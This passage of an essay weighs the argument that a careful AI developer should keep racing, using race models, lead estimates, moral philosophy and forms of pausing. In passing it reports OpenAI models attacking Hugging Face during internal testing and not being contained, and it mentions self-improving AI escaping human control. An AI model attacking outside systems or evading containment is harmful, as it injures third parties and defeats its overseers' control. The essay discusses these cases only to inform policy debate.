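4. The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the runner-up hates losing so much that its enmity is 1, the chance is 80%. These numbers are far too high to be forecasts, but they support Amodei's view that a developer with a longer lead can take more precautions. In this model, good intentions may not be enough, because the leader's safety level depends on its lead and on the runner-up's enmity. Even a very conscientious leader has to reduce safety if a hostile rival is close behind.

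The model gives much less support to the idea that a careful team should stay in the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every capability within a certain range is equally likely, so with three or more teams, the average gap between first and second equals the average gap between second and third. If the leader drops out, the runner-up has a lead of the same average size, and the average risk does not change. If the runner-up drops out instead, the leader's margin doubles on average and the race becomes safer. When teams know one another's capabilities, no team in this model makes the race safer on average by staying in it.

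This result depends on the assumption that every team would be equally careful in the same position, which defenders of the race argument reject. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first AI decides the outcome and that teams cannot copy one another's technology or safeguards. The model therefore cannot show whether Anthropic should stay in the race, because that depends on how much real companies differ and how they influence one another.

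### How far behind the rivals are

If Anthropic alone stopped, other American companies would probably reach the same capability soon. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. According to CA23, Anthropic's actions suggest that it is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it will then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would use AI to speed up progress again and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other AI.

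A lead this short strengthens the premise that rivals would reach the same capabilities anyway, but it makes being first less useful. Amodei has written that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A one-month lead would give a careful developer at most a twelfth of that time. The developer could still choose better safeguards than a rival would, but only ones it already knew about.

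Anthropic has since put its lead at risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company said on 30 November, the day after CA23's post, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If its current lead is under a month and its rivals don't slow down, they should overtake it. The coming months may give some evidence of how much influence Anthropic loses when it is not in front.

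Chinese developers are further behind. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan said the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones, and that limited computing power holds Chinese companies back. Anthropic also cites this shortage when it argues for an American lead. According to The Decoder, the company points to an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei has 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

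If a developer used a quarter of its lead for safety, as Amodei suggested, an eight-month lead would allow a two-month delay. That is far less than the six months he had in mind in 2025.

Chinese companies have stayed this close with so few chips partly because they learn from American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder reports that they also obtain American computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres. If Anthropic is right about distillation, American developers shorten the Chinese lag each time they release a better model. If all American developers stopped, Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy and would probably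 slow down, although they could continue on their own.

If Anthropic alone stopped, the United States would keep nearly all of its lead over China, because OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic. Chinese companies could still copy OpenAI and Google. The argument about China therefore gives the United States a much stronger reason not to stop alone than it gives any single American company.

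The consequences of losing the lead to China are also unclear. In a policy paper about AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Having a slightly better model does not guarantee winning a war, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these unimportant.

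### Whether the rivals are less careful

The relevant comparison is with the developer most likely to take Anthropic's place. If Anthropic stopped, that would probably be OpenAI or Google, not the least careful company in the industry.

OpenAI's failure to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face is one piece of evidence that it is less careful than Anthropic. CA23 is critical of Anthropic but describes its models as obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, meaning bad behaviour that people can already observe.

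But the gap may be small. Amodei acknowledges that similar though less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, whose biological weapons filters also had a long lapse. The two companies received similar ratings for security. OpenAI's decision to pause training in September 2026 also counts against the assumption that a rival would never stop.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan for slowing AI progress. Expressing support is easy, but their responses make it less safe to assume that their companies would keep racing if Anthropic stopped.

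For these reasons, if a rival's risk is 2%, the careful developer's may be closer to 1.8% than to 1%. At 1.8%, staying in the race would reduce the total risk by only 0.08 percentage points, and a 4% increase in everyone's risk would cancel the benefit. The gap between the two developers is probably wider if the likely successor is xAI, whose policy set the limit least connected to actual harm, or a company outside the United States that faces little public scrutiny, so defenders of the race argument should say which rival they have in mind.

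### Whether good practices have spread

The best evidence for a race to the top is that most frontier developers have followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. CA23 concludes that Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

However, it is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic caused, because the Seoul commitments and later rules in Europe and California also pushed developers to publish frameworks. Governments might have asked for something similar without Anthropic's example, though they may have found it easier to demand a practice that one company had already shown to be workable.

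The mechanism Amodei describes may also spread weaker practices. Anthropic added a competitor clause to its policy in October 2024, and OpenAI published one six months later. This does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since any company facing competition might have thought of such a clause.

A more recent test involves embedded evaluators, outsiders who check whether a company follows its safety practices and have the same kind of access to its work as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September 2026 and has started working with some evaluators. Amodei points out that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry, as one would expect if leading by example works.

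Karpf doubts that embedding evaluators in AI companies will work for long. Banks have supervisors embedded among their staff only because governments require it. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees beside them will want jobs at the company, and those who earn as much will depend on the industry's money. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence against this prediction about incentives. But Karpf gives good reason to expect that a voluntary practice will become much less effective as it spreads, unless a government enforces it.

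Even if practices spread, the careful developer may not need to lead. Amodei says a company further back has some influence, though less. In the worked example, suppose a developer deliberately stays behind the frontier and is never first, but its influence still cuts its rivals' risk from 2% to 1.5%. The total risk is then 1.5%. Leading would reduce it to 1.3%, but if leading also raised everyone's risk by more than about 15% compared with following, following would be safer. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for staying close to the frontier than for pushing it forward.

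### Whether leading speeds up the field

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Many of Anthropic's critics think it has done more to speed up AI development than to make it safer. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined others in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed,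 including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The text condemns Anthropic's conduct but doesn't estimate what would happen if the company stopped. Its signatories also disagree about AI itself. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster technological progress. The signatures therefore show widespread distrust of Anthropic's claim to be the careful developer, but they don't show that the signatories agree the race would be slower without it.

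*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) comes closer to such a forecast. In it, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, accuses Anthropic of "kickstarting and accelerating" the pursuit of recursive self-improvement. The statement cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which Anthropic offered investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", a share filing for the figure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and METR's evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of development. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some argue it has pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

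Most of this evidence concerns how fast Anthropic itself is moving. It counts against the race argument only if Anthropic also makes other developers move faster, or reaches dangerous capabilities much earlier than they would have. Anthropic could speed them up by releasing models that rivals distil, by showing investors that a method works, or by frightening competitors into releasing models early. Anthropic's complaint about Chinese companies supports the first possibility. Any figure for the total effect is a guess, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

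The worked example at least shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose each additional year of safety research would cut everyone's risk by a fifth. A developer whose presence brings dangerous AI forward by one year then raises everyone's risk by a quarter, from 1% to 1.25% and from 2% to 2.5%, which is exactly enough to cancel the benefit of staying. Less acceleration would cancel it if a year of research reduced risk by more. For example, about four months would be enough if a year cut the risk in half.

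This creates a difficulty for Amodei in particular. If an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as he believes, then every month by which Anthropic has accelerated the industry took away valuable time for reducing it. He could answer that the early years mattered less. In his view, slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of powerful ones. But slowing down in 2023 would have delayed the models of 2026, and researchers could have used the extra time once those models existed. That time would have been wasted only if rivals had caught up to the same point anyway.

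### What a developer gives up by stopping

A developer that stops training more powerful models could stay in business. It could go on selling its existing models, study them, publish safety research and lobby for laws. Amodei himself describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so a company that had stopped could keep learning from them for some time. Irving (2026) makes a related objection in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, arguing that Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal, since a company could move its staff to safety work and resume training if nobody followed.

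The company's influence would still decline. Customers would move to better models, ambitious researchers would leave, and the company would know less and less about its rivals' systems. One of the arguments CA23 lists in Anthropic's favour is that commercial success is useful for influencing policy. Newer models are harder to monitor, which suggests that safeguards that work on a model from 2026 might not work on one from 2028.

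Stopping might also give a developer a different kind of influence. If a leading company gave up billions of dollars because it thought its next model was too dangerous, governments would find it harder to dismiss the danger as marketing. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that require its competitors to do the same. Anthropic would probably be more credible in asking for such a law after stopping, but it would have less money to campaign for it. No frontier developer has tried this, so supporters and opponents of stopping are both guessing how governments would react.

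### A lower risk that is still too high

If every premise of the race argument is true and the figures in the worked example are right, the careful developer cuts the total risk from 2% to 1.6% by staying in the race. That is still sixteen times the limit of 0.1%. The risk from the developer's own AI is also still too high, and it is no lower than it would be if the developer had no rivals. The argument therefore shows that continuing is less dangerous than stopping, but not that it is safe enough.

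The claim that a company is more careful than its rivals is easy to confuse with the claim that its safeguards are good enough, because a company can express either by calling itself the responsible choice. Mowshowitz (2026) separates the two in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". A developer that relies on the race argument cannot honestly tell the public that its safeguards are good enough, because if they were, it would not need the argument.

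Some estimates of the danger are much higher than those in the example. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If Anthropic's presence reduced that chance from 12.5% to 10%, the same proportional improvement as in the example, it would be an enormous achievement, but the remaining risk would still be a hundred times the limit.

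## Whether rivals' conduct can justify one's own

Even if the forecast behind the race argument is correct, and a careful developer cuts the total risk from 2% to 1.6% by staying in the race, it might still be wrong for that developer to build a model it knows is too dangerous. Philosophers debated this kind of excuse long before frontier models existed, mostly with examples about weapons.

### Two chemists

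In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a new chemistry PhD with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

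Utilitarians, who judge acts by their overall consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted this answer because it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), a set of course notes, calls the view Williams rejected "negative responsibility". On that view, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for what the keener chemist then does.

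Williams was less sure about a second case. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams allowed that Jim perhaps ought to accept, but denied that this was obvious.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a scientist who is taking up weapons research. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says that someone else will do it anyway. Glover noticed that this excuse would cover almost anything, even contract killing, since someone else will always be willing to do it. He still found it hard to refute. He concluded that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference once we count all its effects, but that people who use the excuse have usually left some effects out.

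Politicians make a similar argument for selling weapons to oppressive governments, which could buy them elsewhere. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the "inconsequence argument", because on this view the sale leaves the victims no worse off, and argues that it often fails to justify the sale. A careful AI developer has a better case than an arms dealer, because the developer claims to leave people safer.

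### If only outcomes count

On the view that only outcomes matter, George should take the job and the developer should continue, provided they have counted all the effects. Glover lists several the scientist is likely to miss. Refusing would leave time for more useful research, might make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and would let the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who took the job to slow the weapons work would have to deceive people constantly, and might find the habit hard to confine to work.

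Glover granted that these effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure and has a large family to feed. But if someone like Bertrand Russell went against the crowd, it could matter enormously. A frontier developer is much more like Russell, because governments and rivals would notice if it stopped. They also notice when a company that calls AI dangerous keeps building it. Any estimate that continuing lowers the total risk has to include both effects.

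George's choice is also easier to justify than a company's in one respect. He would fill a post that exists anyway, so the laboratory employs the same number of chemists whatever he decides. A frontier developer that stays in the race adds another competitor, with its own models that people can steal or misuse. The story therefore fits an engineer considering a job at such a company better than it fits the company.

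In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager would miss a single bean, but each bandit still gets a whole lunch's worth, and the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many people together cause a harm that is a matter of degree, each is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share.

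This is a good reply to a developer that defends its model by saying it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If ten developers each speed up the race by an amount too small to notice, each is responsible for a tenth of the acceleration. The reply doesn't work for harms with a sharp threshold, which Glover treats separately. Once a candidate is a thousand votes ahead, one more vote changes nothing. Similarly, if anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain weapon, a second model with the same ability may add almost no risk.

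### Acts that are wrong whoever else would do them

Some people think certain acts are wrong even if refusing to do them makes things worse. Glover calls a moderate version of this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture, in which he said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. A developer that followed the principle would refuse to gamble with other people's lives, whatever its rivals did. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks duties can forbid an act whatever its results), but still thinks building something that might kill everyone breaks a rule of this kind.

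Glover's main objection is that keeping our own hands clean can harm other people. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the extra 0.4 percentage points of risk from stopping amount to 4,000 expected deaths. Glover retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel starts to pull her out with an onion because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover also warns that our admiration for people who refuse on principle doesn't make their decision right.

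Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), asks whether any deontological rule forbids supporting the least irresponsible AI company. He first considers the test of whether an act would be bad if everyone did it. The test correctly rules out assassinating elected leaders, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be better. Alexander therefore adds an exception that lets you break a rule others are already breaking if keeping it would let an enemy take advantage of you.

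Alexander concludes that supporting a careful AI company is not forbidden, because so many people already work for or invest in AI companies. But he notes that the same reasoning would allow someone to become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. This is a serious problem for the exception. It also seems to matter who broke the rule first. Alexander says that if no country had an army or planned to have one, the first to build one would be acting immorally. A developer that helped start the race therefore has a weaker claim to the exception than one that joined later.

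*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that such a rule binds only people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. An engineer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible would then do nothing wrong by joining. This argument does not help the developer in the worked case, which believes its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A company could also escape the rule by refusing to take the danger seriously. Commenters on the reply add that a rule is less useful for coordinating people if it changes with each person's beliefs. Basing the rule on what the developer would be justified in believing avoids the worst of these problems.

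### The lesser evil and its conditions

On an intermediate view, people may sometimes infringe a right to prevent a much greater harm. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most philosophers who believe in rights think the bystander may divert it. Most of them also think the bystander may leave it alone, although Helen Frowe argues that people with a lesser-evil justification like this one nearly always have to act on it. On the majority view, a developer with such a justification may continue but does nothing wrong if it stops.

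There are good reasons to be suspicious when a company uses its rivals' conduct to justify its own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses a company that might mistreat Emma, a digital emulation of a human brain, on the grounds that this is the lesser evil in a race with other companies. The paper points out that many historical atrocities involved harming outsiders for the supposed good of one's own group. Anyone who makes the lesser-evil argument should therefore have to show that certain conditions hold.

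The race argument justifies only the steps a developer must take to reduce the total risk, just as a bystander who can reach a trolley's brake may not divert the trolley towards the person on the side track. One version of the worked case attributed 0.6 percentage points of the 1% risk to misuse after release. If the developer could keep its influence by using the model only inside the company, the argument would not justify releasing it. The developer might answer that it needs the revenue, but that is a better reason to sell access to the model than to give away its weights.

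The harm prevented must also be large in proportion to the harm done. By staying in the race, the careful developer in the earlier example creates a 0.4% chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe (a 40% chance of being first, times a 1% risk). It also reduces the chance that a rival's AI causes one from 2% to 1.2%, so it prevents twice as much risk as it creates. This ratio depends only on how much more careful the developer is than its rivals, because its chance of being first cancels out.

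| Risk from the careful developer's AI | Risk it creates by staying | Rivals' risk it prevents | Ratio of prevented to created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 5 to 1, as with the trolley |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 to 1 |
| 1.8% | 0.72% | 0.8% | 10 to 9 |

The last row is like killing nine people to save ten, which few believers in rights would accept, except that mostly the same people face both risks, and each of them is a little safer if the developer stays. The person on the side track, by contrast, would have been safe if the bystander had done nothing. The people at risk from AI are more like Jim's captives, who beg him to accept because a one in twenty chance of being shot is better than certain death. A developer may therefore need a lower ratio than the bystander, but it still has to be sure that it is more careful than its rivals. At 10 to 9, a small mistake about this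 would mean it created more risk than it prevented.

The developer must also have no better option, such as staying behind the frontier or the temporary pause that Irving proposes. If its influence cuts its rivals' risk to 1.5% whether it leads or follows, then leading creates 0.4 percentage points of risk from its own AI and prevents 0.6 points of risk from its rivals' AI, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. As in Horton's rescue case, someone who is free to do nothing may still not be free to choose a worse way of acting when a better one is available.

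Finally, someone who does harm because of an emergency should try to end the emergency. Jim should argue with the captain before he picks up the gun. A developer should tell governments plainly that its model is too dangerous, and support laws that would stop both it and its rivals. Anthropic has done some of this by calling for a slower pace and inviting outside evaluators. But racing can make the emergency harder to end. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports the argument that Alexander's Plan C could create mistrust among the safety-focused companies, which would have to trust one another to pause together. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that the leading company has a special responsibility to avoid fueling a dangerous race.

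A developer faces this choice again with every model, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem chooses only once. Each time, the developer has to check whether its rivals have become more careful or a treaty has become possible.

### What the people at risk can say

Sven Ove Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) sorts the people involved in a risky decision into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles, and the analysis looks for ethically troubling combinations. A driver has all three roles, and so do the executives of a frontier developer, since a catastrophe could kill them too. Most other people are exposed without a say, and some gain very little. In lecture slides on the website of KTH, a university in Stockholm, Hansson calls it a "myth" that decisions about risk should weigh total risks against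 total benefits, since rights, consent and fairness matter as well.

The developer can reply that staying in the race makes nearly everyone individually safer, rather than only improving the total. This is a strong reply, but it has gaps. A developer can harm people whom its rivals would have left alone. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and even if OpenAI was making the world safer overall, that would be little comfort to Hugging Face. The reply also takes the rivals' conduct as given. Everyone can complain of being at greater risk than if nobody built such models, and that complaint goes unanswered if each developer responds by pointing at the others.

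Consent is a further problem. The captives in Jim's case asked him to shoot, but the public has not asked any company to race on its behalf. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would improve the patient's chances. No developer could get permission from eight billion people. Elected governments are an imperfect substitute, but they can speak for many of the people at risk. If a government with accurate information told a developer to stop, the developer could hardly still claim to act for that country's citizens.

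### A justification that every racer can give

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares Plan C with a bluntly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He thinks that, despite their very different tones, both recommend basically the same thing: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against the plan. The essay distinguishes asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Racing is symmetric, since a lead gives a company the same power whether or not it deserves it.

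*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it "benevolent preemption" when a developer that believes its rivals are less safe feels a moral duty to deploy its AI sooner. If the rivals believe the same about that developer, they all hurry. But if four companies each think they are the most careful, at least three are mistaken, and without other evidence an outsider should give each a one in four chance of being right.

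One of the four could still be right, and outside tests might show that it is much safer. But a company's own confidence is weak evidence that it is safer, because its mistaken rivals are confident too. Alexander makes this point about assassins, writing that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. He thinks everyone should therefore hold back, including the few who are right. He thinks AI is different because so many companies have already joined the race, but that does not make any of them better at judging itself.

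The race argument is also partly self-fulfilling, as *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out about its own case. Companies race because they fear one another, and if they all dropped the argument, they would have much less to fear. But this does not settle what one company should do alone. As Glover explains, a country that disarms because the world would be better if everyone did may be destroyed. Buterin's argument therefore gives developers a better reason to seek an agreement, and to distrust their opinion of themselves, than it gives any one of them to stop alone.

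Glover thought that a scientist who relied on the excuse could sometimes keep the reasoning secret so that others would not abuse it. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes on his essay, describes the worry that people would otherwise rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. A company that has to explain itself to thousands of employees and investors cannot keep the argument secret from its rivals.

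### Elections, armies and militias

Alexander answered Buterin with several analogies, which Pace quotes. In one, Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both major American parties include many bad people. The analogy is sound in that refusing to choose does not make the options go away. But one party would govern anyway, and voting for the better one does not make either more dangerous. The analogy fits a customer or employee choosing between companies better than a company deciding whether to build. An election also differs from a company's decision in that the people exposed to the result can usually vote.

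Alexander also says that he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, although war is evil. Like Ukraine, a careful developer may face opponents who will not stop just because it does. But Ukraine is fighting an invader, while a developer's model does nothing to stop a rival from training its own and puts bystanders in danger. The analogy would be closer if Ukraine's weapons had a 1% chance of killing people all over the world. Alexander could reply that a safe superintelligence might one day serve as a defensive weapon, protecting everyone from dangerous ones, but this would require the developer to have made it safe.

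Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they threaten everyone. Alexander opposes a country giving up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. However, a nuclear arsenal can deter an attack without anyone firing it, whereas a developer has to build and run its AI to get the benefit, which creates the risk. Stopping is also less drastic than disarming, because a developer that stops training stronger models keeps the ones it has, like a country that stops adding to its arsenal.

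(Alexander also stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people do not dominate it. One more user does very little harm, so this tells us less about building a frontier model.)

Pace replies with analogies in which the supposedly better side creates the same danger. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. The analogy shows how little authority the militia has to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. But Pace's story includes a government strong enough to stop both groups. Alexander is worried about a world in which nobody stops the other side, and the militia's plan is harder to condemn in that world.

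Pace similarly changes the nuclear example so that if anyone fires more than 100 nuclear weapons, smoke blocks the sun, crops die and humanity goes extinct. Badistan is secretly building enough weapons to threaten Goodistan with extinction and take power, so Thirdistan races to make the same threat first, planning to disarm Badistan afterwards. This corrects a weakness in Alexander's version, since Thirdistan's weapons endanger the people it claims it will protect. But Thirdistan intends to threaten everyone with extinction, while a careful developer hopes its AI will never endanger anyone. Pace again asks what to do once somebody has disrupted Badistan's plan.

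Pace and Alexander are partly answering different questions. Pace asks how someone with the power to stop both sides should treat them, while Alexander asks what one side should do when nobody has that power. One can consistently think that a government should stop every developer and that a careful developer may continue until that happens. A developer that believes this should welcome a government order to stop.

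In another of Pace's examples, a social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying. Some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to make safe once everyone has joined. This fairly represents the part of Plan C that delays most of the safety work until the AI is nearly superintelligent. It is less fair about timing, because the competitor would kill people as it grew, whereas a developer might make its AI safe before anything terrible happened.

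In a last example, Pace asks whether an employee should stay at an AI safety company that starts building a doomsday device. The company's justification is that it has better people than its competitor and is slightly smarter about safety. A doomsday device has no good use, so the example leaves out the benefits that developers expect from AI. But it does show that being slightly more careful matters little if the product will probably kill everyone anyway. Alexander's case for staying depends on Plan C having a reasonable chance of success, so it gives no reason to stay to an employee who thinks Plan C has almost no chance.

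## Delays, conditional pauses and agreed limits on pace

A developer whose safeguards are insufficient has options between carrying on and quitting. It can hold a model back for a few weeks, use it for fewer tasks, or pause training long enough to give other developers a chance to join the pause. These measures set a developer back less than leaving the race would, so the race argument is weaker against them, but most of them meet only part of an adequacy duty.

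In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development depends on progress in making models safe, the ability to judge how risky they are, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Restraint achieves little without the other two. If a developer stops for two months and learns nothing, the model in the worked case still has a 1% risk when work resumes.

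The table compares six forms of restraint, using the earlier split of that 1% into 0.6% from misuse after release, 0.25% from internal use and 0.15% from theft.

| Form | What the developer does | Part of the adequacy duty it meets | Cost if rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding release | Keeps the model from the public, or gives it only to chosen customers | Removes most of the 0.6% from misuse, but not the risk from internal use or theft | Revenue and customers, but little technical ground, because research goes on |
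| Limiting internal deployment | Lets fewer employees use the model, or bars it from some tasks | Reduces the 0.25% from internal use | Slower research, while rivals use their best models to build the next ones |
| Delaying training | Starts the next training run later | Adds no risk from the next model until the run starts, but leaves the risk from existing models | A later model, though smaller experiments can make up some of the time |
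| Unilateral pause with a set end | Stops all frontier training until a fixed date, whatever others do | Meets the duty for new models until that date, and afterwards only if the safeguards have become good enough | Up to the whole length of the pause |
| Conditional pause | Stops, or stays stopped, only if others stop too | Meets the duty for new models while the others take part | Little, because the pause never starts or soon lapses |
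| Agreed pacing | Slows down together with competitors, under common limits | Gives everyone time to improve safeguards, but each model must still be safe enough | Outsiders catch up, but participants do not lose ground to one another |

A delay with a fixed end date may end before the safeguards work. Delaying until they work could meet the duty in full, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take, so a developer in a race gives up much more by promising it.

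None of these measures requires a developer to switch off the models people already use. Scott Alexander makes fun of the belief that a pause would require this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. He also makes fun of a second confusion. A supporter proposes that the United States and China both slow the training of new models while existing ones keep running, but the opponent keeps replying as if only the United States would pause.

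### A pause that lapses if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally on 3 November 2026. Irving argues that Alexander's conclusions fail against a limited pause, which would work roughly as follows:

1. One frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. This could cover only its frontier training runs, or also small experiments meant to make models more capable.
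2. It defines the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. Over time it works with other companies and countries to make the definition stricter and easier for them to adopt.
3. Its staff move to alignment and product work, so the company does not have to dismiss them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, training resumes.

The second step makes this pause easier to start than a joint one, which would require several companies to agree first on what counts as capability research.

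The earlier worked example shows why the last step matters. The total risk was 1.6% if the careful developer stayed in the race and 2% if it left. Suppose that a short pause nobody joined would reduce the developer's chance of being first from 40% to 30%, raising the total risk to 1.7%. Suppose also that a joint pause would give everyone time to cut their risk by a quarter, lowering the total to 1.2%. If there were a 20% chance that rivals would join, the expected risk from trying the short pause would be 1.6%, the same as from staying in the race. If the developer instead stayed out for as long as its rivals refused to join, the risk without them would be 2%, and the chance of their joining would have to be 50% to break even. These figures are illustrative, but a pause that lapses always breaks even at a lower chance of rivals joining than one that does not.

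A rival that wants to race, and knows the pause will lapse, can wait it out and gain a few weeks. The proposal depends on there being other rivals that would like to slow down but are afraid to do it alone, or that would be embarrassed to carry on.

Some people have the opposite fear, that a halt in AI development might never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely and compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its developers believe, people will not forget about it. The fear is even harder to justify when a single company pauses, since its competitors would still be training models.

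Irving denies that it is strictly easier to persuade a company to promise a pause on the condition that others pause too, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until they do. The company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies don't tend to act on such evidence. If one rival stops its largest training runs but continues with small experiments, and another says nothing, the company has to decide whether its condition has been met, and it has a strong commercial reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic's own duties to delay have the same weakness.

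A company that pauses first can do so without evidence about what other companies are doing. It still has to judge later whether they have actually paused or only announced that they will, but by then it has already stopped and publicly invited its rivals to respond.

### Restraint and statements before November 2026

Developers have held back models before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a market that soon became enormous, but it still became one of the leading developers.

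The company also kept its Mythos-class models from general access until June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published that month, discusses the risks these models pose to cybersecurity. Delaying public access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same help.

OpenAI's training pause in September went further because it was to last until the company was confident of additional safeguards. That condition is close to an adequacy duty, though the company did not have to convince anyone else.

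The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, which they wrote that the world lacks today. They did not ask their own companies to slow down. One signatory, the AI researcher Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the industry want the option of slowing down, but not that they think one company should slow down first.

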